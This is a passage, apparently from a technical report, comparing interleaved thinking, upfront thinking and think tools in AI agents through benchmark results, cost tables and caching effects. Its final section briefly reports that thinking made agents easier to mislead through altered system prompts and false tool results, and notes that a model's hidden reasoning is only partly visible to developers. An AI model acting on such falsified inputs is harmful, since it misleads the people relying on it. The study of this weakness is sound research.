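Many agent programs edit the conversation for harmless reasons. Some put the current time in the system prompt and update it with each request, which on Claude invalidates every thinking block so far. Others add a reminder after each tool result and delete it on the next request so that old reminders don't pile up, but on Claude the deletion also counts as an edit. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the support article, gives alternatives, such as leaving the system prompt unchanged and adding any new instruction as a message at the point where it takes effect.

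Long conversations are harder, because at some point the program has to shorten them. A common method is to replace the oldest messages with a summary and keep the recent ones word for word. This breaks both companies' rules, since the recent reasoning now follows text that wasn't there when the model wrote it. A program can delete the oldest messages without replacing them when it uses GPT-6.2, but doing so with Claude fails the check. Anthropic recommends summarising the entire conversation in one message and continuing from there, which leaves no old thinking blocks to fail the check. It can also shorten the conversation on its own servers, where the changes don't count as edits.

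When reasoning disappears, the agent can usually continue, but it may have to repeat work. OpenAI warns that the agent's answers may get worse and use more tokens. Anthropic also reports that dropping thinking blocks can significantly increase output, and advises developers to rely on it only until they have fixed their program.

### How this differs from a think tool

As the cancelled-flight example showed, a think tool takes up a step of its own, while interleaved thinking needs no additional call.

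Training also differs. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini to reason, which included training them to think around tool calls before release. A model with a think tool has probably been trained extensively to call tools, but perhaps little to call one that returns nothing, so it depends more on the tool's description to determine when to think.

Developers write the think tool's description and can include examples of good thoughts in it. They have less direct control over the form of native thinking, but can still influence it through an effort level and instructions in the system prompt, such as a checklist of rules.

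A think tool records thoughts as ordinary text, so another model can still read them if the conversation switches models. To keep an agent's conclusions available after a switch, a developer could have the agent record them through a tool, even if it does most of its reasoning natively.

Developers can sometimes force a model to call a particular tool. On Claude models that allow this with adaptive thinking, the response begins with the forced call and contains no thinking block, so forcing a call to the think tool would replace Claude's native thinking at that step instead of adding to it. Several of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reject forced calls altogether.

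### Anthropic's revised advice

Anthropic's original article on the think tool distinguished the tool from extended thinking by when the reasoning happened. Interleaved thinking removes most of that distinction, because Claude can now think both before its first action and after a tool result without calling a separate tool.

This is probably the main reason Anthropic later added a note above the article recommending extended thinking over a dedicated think tool "in most cases". The note, which is undated, refers only to improvements in extended thinking and doesn't mention interleaving. In it, Anthropic claims that extended thinking has similar benefits with "better integration and performance", but gives no measurements.

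A think tool still makes sense for Claude models that cannot interleave thinking, such as Haiku 4.5, and for Opus 4.6 with a fixed thinking budget. It may also be useful when a developer has turned native thinking off.

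## How much does an agent gain from thinking between tool calls?

The evidence on whether thinking between tool calls helps an agent is mixed. It greatly improved small models at competition mathematics, but other models got worse at choosing tools when they could think. A separate question is whether to keep that thinking in the context for later steps. OpenAI, Cursor and MiniMax each found that their agents did better with the earlier reasoning kept, though the gain ranged from about two percentage points to more than twenty. None of these experiments compared interleaved thinking with upfront thinking.

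### Four agents at the third step

Suppose an agent has called two tools and is about to take its third step. As before, $r$ is reasoning, $a$ is an action and $o$ is an observation.

| Agent | What it can read from this turn | What it writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved thinking, reasoning kept | $r_1, a_1, o_1, r_2, a_2, o_2$ | $r_3, a_3$ |
| Interleaved thinking, reasoning dropped | $a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2$ | $r_3, a_3$ |
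| Upfront thinking | $r_1, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2$ | $a_3$ |
| No thinking | $a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2$ | $a_3$ |

The first agent keeps its reasoning and the second drops it, so the difference between their results shows the value of keeping it. The second and fourth agents read the same text, but only the second thinks afresh at each step, so comparing them shows the value of that thinking. The comparison between interleaved and upfront thinking is between the first agent and the third. Unlike the second agent, the third can still read its original plan.

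### OpenAI's and Cursor's tests

In its guide for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports "about a 3% improvement" on SWE-bench from passing reasoning items back, with the same prompt and set-up. It does not name the model it tested or say whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points. The gain is small either way. An agent that solved 60% of the problems would solve 61.8% with a relative gain, or 63% with a gain in percentage points.

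OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* reports that GPT-5's score in the retail domain of τ-bench rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when OpenAI moved the agent from the Chat Completions interface to the Responses interface and passed its reasoning back. Switching interfaces is a natural test because Chat Completions cannot carry the reasoning, but the gain also includes the effect of any other difference between the interfaces.

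The 4.3-point gain amounts to about five of the 115 retail tasks. OpenAI calls improvements of this kind statistically significant but does not give the number of runs. If it ran the tasks only once in each set-up, the gain would be less than one standard error.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in programming agent, found a much larger effect. In a December post, Cursor (2025) reports that removing the reasoning traces from GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for programming agents, "caused a 30% performance drop" on Cursor Bench. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because Cursor Bench is the company's internal set of evaluations. Cursor does not say whether the drop is relative or in percentage points, either. A score of 60% would fall to 42% if the drop is relative and to 30% if it is in points.

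According to Cursor, a Codex model without its reasoning traces has to infer its earlier reasoning. It may lose track of subgoals, call tools in the wrong order or repeatedly work out the same steps. Cursor now has an automatic alert for missing reasoning.

Cursor contrasts its result with OpenAI's 3%, which it says is for GPT-5. The gap may be partly due to the different tasks, and partly to a difference between the models that the two companies describe in their posts. Codex models cannot write ordinary messages to the user until the end of a turn, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write plans and progress updates between tool calls. Those messages stay in the context when a program deletes the reasoning, so GPT-5 may still have its plan, while a Codex model would have only its tool calls and their results. Neither company tested this explanation.

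### MiniMax-M2 on five benchmarks

MiniMax (2025) published a broader comparison a week after it released M2. Many developers were running the model without passing its reasoning back, and MiniMax wanted to show them how much this hurt performance. The last column below is the gain from passing the reasoning back, divided by the failure rate without it.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Gain in points | Share of failures avoided |
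|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 | 7% |
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 | 64% |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 | 24% |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 | 18% |

BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and xBench is another test for agents.

MiniMax does not report margins of error, the number of runs or which τ²-bench domains it used. The SWE-bench gain is 11 problems out of 500, which could easily be luck, because the standard error would be about three points if each set-up was run once. The GAIA gain is also uncertain. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* uses a 103-question version of GAIA in another experiment, and on that version the gain would be only eight questions. The τ²-bench gain is much less likely to be luck, because 23 points would be about four standard errors even on the 114 tasks of the telecom domain alone.

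### Why the gain varies tenfold

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest gain in points, in relative terms and in the share of failures avoided, so the range is not only due to how the gain is expressed.

One likely reason scores rose more on BrowseComp than on SWE-bench is that a programming agent stores much of its progress outside its reasoning. If it works out that a function mishandles empty lists and fixes the function, the fix is in the file and the edit is in the context, so deleting the thought that led to the edit loses little. An agent searching the web, by contrast, may read ten pages and rule out eight candidates. The pages stay in the context, but the reasons for rejecting each candidate may be written only in its thoughts. If those thoughts are deleted, it has to reread the pages or repeat the searches.

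This explanation fits τ²-bench less well, because a customer-service agent often tells the customer what it has concluded, and those messages remain after the deletion. GPT-5 also gained only 4.3 points on the older retail test, so the effect is not always large on customer-service tasks.

The two tests may have deleted different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5 loses its reasoning whenever the customer sends a new message, even on the Responses interface, so OpenAI could measure only the value of keeping it within a turn. MiniMax recommends keeping M2's reasoning throughout the conversation. If MiniMax did so in its test, the agent with dropped reasoning also lost its reasoning from earlier turns. That could matter in the telecom domain, where an agent may guide a customer through a long series of checks.

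Deleting M2's earlier thoughts may also have made it think less at later steps, or not at all. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, and after the deletion, M2's context shows an assistant that calls one tool after another without thinking. If M2 did think less, some of the loss came from missing new thoughts rather than missing old ones. Comparing M2's reasoning token counts in the two set-ups would test this, but MiniMax does not report them.

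### What deleting the reasoning measures

The main weakness of these tests is that they remove earlier reasoning from a model that was trained with access to it. They therefore measure how much the model depends on that reasoning, rather than how much better interleaved thinking is than another design.

Training can make a model dependent on its earlier reasoning or avoid that dependence. OpenAI's 2025 models learned to use their earlier reasoning within a turn and to work without it in later turns.

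Let $K$ be an agent's success rate with interleaved thinking and its reasoning kept, $D$ its rate with the reasoning dropped, and $U$ the rate with upfront thinking. The advantage of interleaved over upfront thinking is

$$K - U = (K - D) + (D - U).$$

A deletion test measures only $K - D$, which is 23 points for M2 on τ²-bench. If M2's score with upfront thinking, $U$, were also 64, interleaving would beat upfront thinking by 23 points. If $U$ were 80, the gain would be seven points, and if it were 90, interleaving would be three points worse. MiniMax's data fit all three cases. MiniMax advises developers to interleave thinking "rather than front-loading it", but reports no test of an upfront agent. The same calculation applies to a think tool, with the tool's score in place of $U$.

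A fair test would train one model for each design, starting from the same base model. Just stopping M2 from thinking after its first step would handicap the upfront agent, as deletion handicaps the interleaved one, because M2 was not trained to work under either condition.

For a developer whose program loses reasoning by mistake, though, $K - D$ is the right number because it measures how much the bug reduces performance. MiniMax and Cursor both used their results to argue for fixing this bug.

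### Training with and without thinking

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained separate models with and without thinking, so its main comparison does not depend on deleting anything. The models solved mathematics and science problems and could run Python code.

The team first turned worked solutions into examples of interleaved thinking. A language model in the role of manager read the full solution and wrote a hint for each step without revealing numerical results. A model in the role of actor followed the hint, writing a thought and some code. In about 10% of the code steps, the team had the program break the code or return a false error, such as a timeout, so that the examples would show how to recover.

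He and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 8,000 problems, once with the thinking and once without it. They then gave the thinking models reinforcement learning. At each step, the reward compared the model's action $a$ with a reference action $a^*$:

$$r = F \cdot \frac{2M}{|a| + |a^*|}.$$

$F$ is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise, $M$ is the total length of the matching stretches of text, and $|a|$ and $|a^*|$ are the lengths of the two actions. The reward does not depend directly on the thoughts, so the model can reason in any way that leads to similar code. But correct code written in a different style can get a low reward.

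The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts at each problem. All the tests cover mathematics except GPQA-Diamond, which covers science.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, no thinking | Interleaved | With RL | Qwen3-4B, no thinking | Interleaved | With RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 40.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.2 | 25.8 | 28.6 | 13.3 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
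| MATH500 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 84.7 | 69.4 | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4 | 38.5 | 48.8 | 31.6 | 39.2 | 49.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 64.0 | 50.9 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 20.0 | 23.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 34.5 | 37.4 | 43.8 |

Interleaved thinking scored higher than no thinking in all 14 comparisons, by 1.7 to 23.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised 12 of the 14 scores and lowered the other two, although the paper describes the improvement as monotonic.

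This is strong evidence that these models benefited from learning to think while using code, but weak evidence about when they should think. Upfront thinking might have produced much of the same gain, since thinking doubled Qwen3-8B's AIME score without any tools in the small-agents study. He and colleagues did not train a model to think upfront. Their thinking models also learned from longer examples, with a limit of 15,000 tokens compared with 7,000 for the other models.

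### The weight of a pizza

The paper's example shows why the timing is hard to judge. In it, a third of a pizza and 3½ cups of orange slices weigh the same as three quarters of a pizza and half a cup of slices, and a cup of slices weighs a quarter of a pound. The task is to find the weight of the pizza as a fraction $m/n$, and then calculate $m - n$.

In the trace with thinking, the model set up the correct equation but misspelled "import" in its code. After reading the error message, it used its next thought to identify the typo, then ran the corrected code. This gave a weight of 9/5 pounds and the right answer, 4.

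In the trace without thinking, the model's first piece of code also failed. The model eventually got past the error, but it had forgotten to convert the half cup of slices into pounds, so it used 1/2 where it needed 1/8. It found a weight of 9/10 pounds and answered −1. It then ran a check, which passed because it tested the answer against the same wrong equation.

Both models got an error message from their first piece of code, and both fixed the problem. One model then gave the wrong answer because of a mistake in its equation, which a model with upfront thinking could have got right before running any code. The model without thinking also did some reasoning, since it wrote out its algebra as ordinary text between pieces of code.

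(Both traces mention a "Navigator's Guide", which is the manager's hint from the data-making process. They may therefore be training examples and not test runs, or the models may have learned to refer to a hint that was no longer there.)

### Short budgets and dropped thoughts

He and colleagues also varied how many tokens the model could spend on thinking at each step. More tokens generally meant higher accuracy. Accuracy levelled off first on easy tests and kept improving on hard ones. With a very small budget, the thinking model could do worse than the model without thinking, especially on hard problems, because its thoughts were shallow or cut short. The gain in accuracy per 1,000 tokens therefore rose at first and then fell.

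A shared token budget complicates comparisons between interleaved and upfront thinking. If both agents can use 4,000 tokens, an interleaved agent that takes eight steps has an average of 500 per thought. That may be too little for a hard step, while the upfront agent can use all 4,000 on its plan.

He and colleagues also compared keeping the thoughts with discarding them after each step. Keeping them helped on all seven benchmarks. The relative gain was 3.2% on MATH500, 9.0% on AIME 2024 and just over 11% on AMC 2023 and GPQA-Diamond. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%, or about ten more correct answers in 240 attempts. It is unclear from the description whether the team trained a model for each condition or ran one model both ways, so the criticism of deletion tests may apply here too.

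The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in the table above also scored 25.8%. If this was the same model, thinking afresh at each step added 11.6 points on AIME 2025 compared with no thinking, and keeping the earlier thoughts added another 4.2, so most of the gain came from the new thinking. However, the examples that He and colleagues generated had only about four steps each, so an agent had few earlier thoughts to lose. Keeping them could matter more in a search or debugging task with fifty steps.

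### Thinking that made tool selection worse

*ToolSearcher*, a study of tool selection, is the clearest negative case. Its main test has 765 requests and a library of about 16,000 tools. The agent sends a query to a search engine, reads five tool descriptions and can then search again, for up to eight rounds. It then lists the tools the request needs.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the listed tools that are right) with recall (the share of the right tools that are listed):

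$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

One request, for dive sites in Thailand and high-quality places to stay nearby, requires two tools. An agent that lists the right dive-site tool and two irrelevant ones has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.4.

The paper tested three general-purpose models with native thinking off and on:

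| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.443 → 0.392 | 0.492 → 0.400 | 0.430 → 0.408 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.461 → 0.268 | 0.490 → 0.275 | 0.466 → 0.280 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.423 → 0.388 | 0.475 → 0.400 | 0.410 → 0.411 |

F1 fell for all three. There are no error bars, so chance might explain the small drop for Qwen3-32B, but the drop for Qwen3.6-27B is far too large for that.

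*ToolSearcher* offers two explanations, that the searches became too broad or that they drifted off target, and the scores fit drift better. An agent whose search had only become too broad would list extra tools, which lowers precision more than recall. Recall fell more than precision in every model, so the thinking agents were missing tools that they had found before. They may have looked in the wrong place or stopped searching too soon, like the Qwen models that reasoned through mathematics problems instead of running Python.

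Training did not fully solve the problem. The paper's method trains a model to search without writing out its reasoning. A variant trained to reason before every search had a lower F1 with both base models (0.462 versus 0.513 with Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.496 versus 0.531 with Qwen3-4B). Its reasoning often just paraphrased the request, perhaps because the training rewarded successful searches and selections but not useful reasoning.

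With reasoning, the smaller model did better in all three groups of requests that involved familiar tools, but worse in all three that involved unfamiliar ones. The share of requests for which it listed exactly the right tools rose slightly, from 31.6% to 33.1%. The 33.1% figure may be wrong, because the reasoning variant's four overall scores also appear under a different method in another of the paper's tables, and one set is probably a copying error.

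The Thailand request shows that an agent can respond well to results without written reasoning. The trained model first searched for dive sites and found the right tool, then searched for accommodation and found the second. A third search turned up nothing useful, and the model listed the two correct tools. It had changed direction after reading the first results, and the search query was enough to express the new plan.

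### One corrected calculation

Examples of interleaved thinking often show an agent catching a mistake in a tool result. A post about Claude Sonnet 4 from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, includes one. The user asks which of four cities is closest to the International Space Station and in which direction the station lies from that city. A Python calculation finds that Vancouver is closest but prints a longitude difference of 243.6°. Claude catches the error, since the shorter way round the Earth can't be more than 180°, and runs a corrected calculation.

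An agent would find it hard to plan for that error before seeing the result, so only an agent that reasons between calls can have this kind of thought. But the correction is still wrong. A difference of 243.6° to the east is 116.4° to the west, so the station lay west of Vancouver. The new output puts it east-southeast, at 110.1°, the same bearing that a separate run had printed for New York.

Claude also reasoned between calls in that separate run, where interleaved thinking was off. After the first lookup, it wrote in ordinary text that the data did not include the station's altitude and that it would try another source. Switching interleaved thinking off in a test may therefore move some of the reasoning into the agent's visible messages, which the program keeps automatically, instead of removing it.

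## What does each design cost, and can an agent skip thinking it does not need?

Thinking adds output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, and the model has to reread its earlier thoughts at every later step. In the worked example below, an agent that thinks at every step costs about 75% more than one that thinks once. Much of that thinking may be unnecessary, since researchers have trained agents to skip it at more than half of their steps on some tasks with almost no loss of success.

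### Where the costs come from

The program sends the whole context at every step, so the developer pays for each token every time the model reads it. A thought costs money once as output, then again as input at every later step while it stays in the context.

With upfront thinking, the user waits for the agent to finish thinking before it acts. Interleaved thinking spreads the wait over the task, and the thoughts gradually fill the context window.

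A think tool adds its definition and instructions to every request. Each thought also usually requires another model call, in which the model reads the whole context only to continue from its own thought. A model that can make several tool calls in one response can avoid the extra model call by writing the thought and the next real tool call together.

### A task with ten tool calls

Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls, one after another, and then answers the user. The prompt is 6,000 tokens long, each tool call takes 100 tokens, each tool result takes 400, and the final answer takes 100. Every thought takes 300 tokens and stays in the context. The think tool's definition and instructions add 500 tokens to the prompt, and its replies are too short to matter.

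The costs below use the list prices for Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *Pricing*, which are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

| Design | Model calls | Output tokens | Input tokens over all calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 11 | 1,100 | 93,500 | 39.6¢ |
| Upfront thinking, one thought | 11 | 1,400 | 96,500 | 41.4¢ |
| Interleaved thinking, every step | 11 | 4,400 | 110,000 | 52.8¢ |
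| Think tool, three thoughts | 14 | 2,000 | 132,900 | 57.2¢ |
| Think tool, before every step | 22 | 4,400 | 234,300 | 102.5¢ |

(The agent with three thoughts has them after the third, sixth and ninth results.)

Most of the cost comes from rereading the same text on each call. Three thoughts through a think tool cost more than eleven interleaved thoughts because they add three calls. Enforced thinking doubles the number of calls and nearly doubles the cost compared with interleaved thinking.

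The delay depends on how fast the model writes. At an assumed 60 tokens per second, each thought takes five seconds. Upfront thinking delays the agent's first tool call by five seconds, while the interleaved agent spends 55 seconds thinking over the whole task. Enforced thinking also takes 55 seconds, plus the overhead of eleven more requests. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that writes up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price.

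A good plan can also save money. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes a prompt that tells the programming agent to decide, before its first tool call, which files it needs, then read them in one batch. If all ten tool calls in the example were independent, the upfront agent could make them together and finish in two model calls instead of eleven, which would cut the cost from 41.4 to 9.7 cents.

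### Prompt caching

Most developers can pay less than this through *prompt caching*, in which the model's provider stores the model's work on the earlier part of a prompt and reuses it at the next step. This works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the stored one. The model's processing of each token depends on everything before it, so after a change it has to process all the later text again.

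On Opus 5.5, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input, and reading it back costs $0.20. If the program caches the whole context at every step, the same five agents cost much less:

| Design | Tokens written to the cache | Tokens read from the cache | Cost including output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 11,000 | 82,500 | 9.4¢ |
| Upfront thinking, one thought | 11,300 | 85,200 | 10.2¢ |
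| Think tool, three thoughts | 12,400 | 120,500 | 12.6¢ |
| Interleaved thinking, every step | 14,000 | 96,000 | 17.7¢ |
| Think tool, before every step | 14,800 | 219,500 | 20.6¢ |

With caching, the three-thought agent becomes cheaper than the interleaved one, and even enforced thinking costs only 16% more than interleaved thinking. Rereading is now so cheap that the number of tokens the agent writes matters more than the number of calls. (Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much in every category, so all the costs would halve.)

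The upfront agent is cheap mainly because it thinks less. If it wrote all 3,300 tokens of thinking at the start, it would cost 18.2 cents, slightly more than the interleaved agent, because it would reread the whole block at every later step.

### What happens to the cache when reasoning disappears

Suppose the interleaved agent has finished the task and the customer sends another message of 50 tokens. If the old thoughts stay, the model reads 14,000 tokens from the cache and processes 450 new ones, for about half a cent. If the interface removes the thoughts, as it does on some older models, the new prompt matches the cached one only for the first 6,000 tokens. The model has to process the other 5,150 tokens again, and the request costs 2.7 cents. The shorter context makes later steps cheaper, but it would take about 33 of them to make up the difference.

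OpenAI gives this reason why its 2025 reasoning models could not fully reuse the cache after a new user message. In its tests, cache use rose from 40% to 80% with a move from the Completions interface to the Responses interface, which can keep reasoning between tool calls. Cached input for o4-mini cost 75% less than ordinary input. If the cache-use figures are shares of all input tokens, the average price of input fell from 70% of the full price to 40%, a saving of about 43%.

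OpenAI does not describe the workload, and removed reasoning may not explain the whole rise. A program that never sends thoughts back has none in its cached prompts, so leaving them out does not affect the cache. OpenAI's servers may also be able to reuse computation from generating a response, which would require the reasoning to stay in place.

Changing the thinking settings can also invalidate the cache. In Anthropic's example of three requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first stored 1,370 tokens in the cache and the second read them back. Before the third, the developer raised the thinking budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and Claude had to process all 1,370 cached tokens again.

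Developers therefore can't save much by adjusting the settings from one step to the next. If the interleaved agent lost its cache just before its sixth step, reprocessing the old text would cost an extra 4.4 cents, as much as seven new thoughts. With some Claude models, developers can avoid this cost by setting a new effort level in a message partway through the conversation, which leaves the earlier text unchanged.

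### Paying for hidden thinking

Anthropic charges for every token of Claude's original thinking, whether the developer receives a summary or nothing at all, so the billed output can be much longer than the visible text. Hiding the thinking lets the answer start to arrive sooner, because the server doesn't send the thinking first.

Hidden reasoning can make up most of a model's output. In one of OpenAI's examples, o4-mini used 148 output tokens when asked for a joke, and 128 of them were reasoning.

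Both companies report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, so developers can measure what thinking costs. On Claude models that keep earlier thinking, those tokens also count as input at later steps. If Anthropic's interface removes a thinking block that the program sent back, Anthropic does not charge for that block.

### Budgets, effort and turning thinking off

For older Claude models with a thinking budget, Anthropic suggests starting at 16,000 tokens or more for complex tasks. It recommends batch jobs for budgets above 32,000 tokens because a live connection may time out.

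On newer models, the effort level affects the whole response, not just the thinking, and Anthropic recommends lowering it first to reduce cost or delay. But effort is only guidance to the model. `max_tokens` sets a strict limit on thinking and visible output together, so a model that thinks for too long may be cut off before it finishes its answer. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI recommends medium effort for everyday interactive programming and the two highest levels for the hardest tasks.

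Developers can't turn thinking off completely in every model. Opus 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models reject the setting, and Sonnet 5.5 lets developers turn off only its upfront thinking. Turning thinking off can also cause problems in models where Anthropic allows it. Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text when thinking is off, and Haiku 5.5 may skip a tool call it needs if the developer has also requested output in JSON, a structured data format.

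Even with thinking off, a model may still reason in its answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Turning thinking off reduced its average token use from 11,394 to 4,062 and its accuracy from 63% to 24%. Another language model judged that 98% of the answers written with thinking off still contained reasoning. The test involved no tools, but Claude Sonnet 4 also reasoned in ordinary text between tool calls in the Space Station example. Counting only the tokens in thinking blocks can therefore overstate the number saved by turning thinking off.

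### Planning at every fourth step

A developer usually does not know in advance which steps need thought, so the agent has to decide. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat this as a comparison of costs and benefits. An agent should make a new plan only if the plan is expected to improve its future results by more than it costs:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

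The first two costs are tokens and delay. The third is the harm from changing plans too often, which they write as

$$C_{\text{noise}} = k \cdot f \cdot (1 - Q),$$

where $f$ is how often the agent plans, $Q$ is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and $k$ is a constant. Frequent planning does little harm if the plans are good, but an agent with poor plans may keep reversing its decisions. Paglieri and colleagues did not measure this cost directly. They expected it to show up as worse results.

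They tested the idea on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with Llama 3.3 70B and no further training. The agent wrote a plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. These are averages over 100 games:

| When the agent planned | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step scored barely higher than never planning, and lower than planning at every fourth step, which used less than a third as many tokens. These differences are small. The score appears to be the share of the game's 22 achievements that the agent unlocked, and if so, a difference of 0.03 is less than one achievement per game.

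A second game gives some evidence that changing plans can waste moves. The agent had to find a route through a network while seeing only the nearby connections. When it planned at every step, it doubled back more than at any other planning frequency. An agent that never planned also doubled back a lot.

The best planning frequency depended on the model and the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the network game as it planned more often, and never planning was among its best settings. It also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the tags around its plans with those from its own thinking format.

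These agents also differ from most interleaved ones in that each new plan replaced the old one in the context, and the agent could see only the last 16 observations. An agent that can reread all its earlier thoughts might change direction less often.

### Training an agent to decide when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues first tried prompting models to plan only when necessary, but the models tended to plan at every step or not at all. So they trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70B model. In each game, the larger model had planned at a fixed interval of 2 to 12 steps. They trained a second version on the same actions with the plans removed. They then trained both versions further with reinforcement learning in the game.

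The model trained with plans scored 0.387 and used 1,714 tokens per game, compared with 0.298 and 878 tokens for the model trained without them. The planning model also slightly outscored the best 70B agent while using 85% fewer tokens. But Paglieri and colleagues did not report results for a model that had the same training but planned at every step, so the evidence against constant planning comes only from the untrained models.

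The initial examples were essential. An 8B model trained with reinforcement learning but without them, using a prompt that let it choose when to plan, scored 0.210 and used 10,819 tokens. The same training without planning gave 0.274.

After the full training, the agent typically went 14 steps between plans. Another language model judged that the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced 41% for a good reason, such as a new threat or low health. That leaves many plans that the agent neither completed in that time nor had a clear reason to replace.

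In a separate test, penalising the agent for each planning token made it plan less often and more briefly, with little effect on its score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write out some of its planning. If so, agents may need less written thinking as training improves.

### Finding thoughts an agent can do without

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a successful run in which the agent thought before every action and look for thoughts that made no difference. They call their training method RACE.

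Beginning with the second step, the method removes one thought and checks how likely the model is to take the same actions without it. The measure for an action $a$ with $M$ tokens is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token:

$$\ell(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(a_m \mid \text{context}, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}).$$

The method leaves the thought out if removing it lowers $\ell$ by no more than a set threshold for the current action and every later one. Otherwise it puts the thought back and moves on to the next. In the cancelled-flight example, removing the thought that no cancellation rule applies would probably make the refusal much less likely, so the method would keep it. The check takes fairly little compute because the model scores actions it has already taken instead of generating new ones.

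The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the shortened runs. During reinforcement learning, they repeated the check on each successful attempt and trained the model to end its thinking immediately at steps where it had not needed to think. The table gives the success rate and the average number of reasoning tokens per attempt on four tests: simulated science experiments, online shopping, tasks in simulated apps, and questions that require a search.

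| Qwen3.5-9B agent | ScienceWorld | WebShop | AppWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasons between actions | 18.5%, 2,210 | 15.6%, 2,713 | 46.2%, 3,134 | 29.3%, 1,281 |
| Untrained, with a think tool | 19.6%, 2,426 | 14.0%, 2,154 | 43.6%, 2,943 | 25.8%, 987 |
| Standard training | 74.6%, 2,073 | 52.0%, 2,702 | 65.3%, 3,545 | 35.8%, 2,163 |
| RACE | 73.3%, 1,403 | 53.4%, 535 | 65.1%, 1,900 | 35.0%, 822 |

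RACE used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens than standard training, and its success rates were within 1.4 points of standard training's. Unlike the Crafter experiment, this one shows no sign that thinking at every step does harm, and the extra thoughts mostly just add expense.

Skipping explains only part of the saving. The RACE agent skipped thinking on 70% of its steps in ScienceWorld and just over half in WebShop and AppWorld, but only 6% in DeepSearch, so most of the saving in DeepSearch must have come from shorter thoughts. A search agent receives new text at almost every step, so it may have fewer steps where an earlier thought is enough.

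Standard reinforcement learning can reverse the reduction in reasoning. When the team fine-tuned the model on shortened runs and then applied standard reinforcement learning, its reasoning on AppWorld rose from 3,330 tokens to 8,574. Its success rate was 67.2%, about two points above both RACE and standard training, so the additional thinking may have helped a little. Cutting reasoning too far can lower the success rate. Another variant used only 124 reasoning tokens per attempt on WebShop, but its success rate fell to 46%.

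The table also includes a rare comparison of a think tool with reasoning between actions on the same model. The think tool scored about a point higher on ScienceWorld and 1.6 to 3.5 points lower on the other three tests. It used fewer reasoning tokens on three of the four tests, but those counts exclude the context tokens that the model rereads in any extra calls.

Token use can vary much more between models than between designs. On AppWorld, GPT-5.5 at medium effort succeeded at 91% of tasks with an average of 1,002 reasoning tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 succeeded at 78% with 17,142. Dividing by the success rate gives about 1,100 and 22,100 tokens per completed task. Differences in how the models split text into tokens could explain only a small part of this twentyfold gap.

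In the ten-call example, an interleaved agent that skipped six of its eleven thoughts would save about 4.5 of its 17.7 cents, or a quarter of the cost. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes another way to save tokens. At steps that need little thought, the model does some extra internal computation instead of writing reasoning text.

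## Who can read the reasoning, and does it make the agent safer?

A developer can read every word an agent writes through a think tool, but sees at most a summary of the native thinking in Claude or OpenAI's hosted models. Readable reasoning makes it easier to check how an agent applied a policy, though it doesn't prove why the agent acted. Thinking does not reliably make agents safer. Raising the reasoning effort only slightly improved compliance with long company policies. In another test, thinking made agents easier to mislead through altered system prompts and false tool results.

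### What the developer sees

Anything an agent writes with a think tool appears in full in its log, next to the lookups and database changes. With native thinking, the company that runs the model decides how much of the reasoning to return.

| Kind of reasoning | What the developer gets by default | The most the developer can get |
|---|---|---|
| Think tool | Full text | Full text |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Summary | Summary |
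| Newer Claude models | No readable text | Summary |
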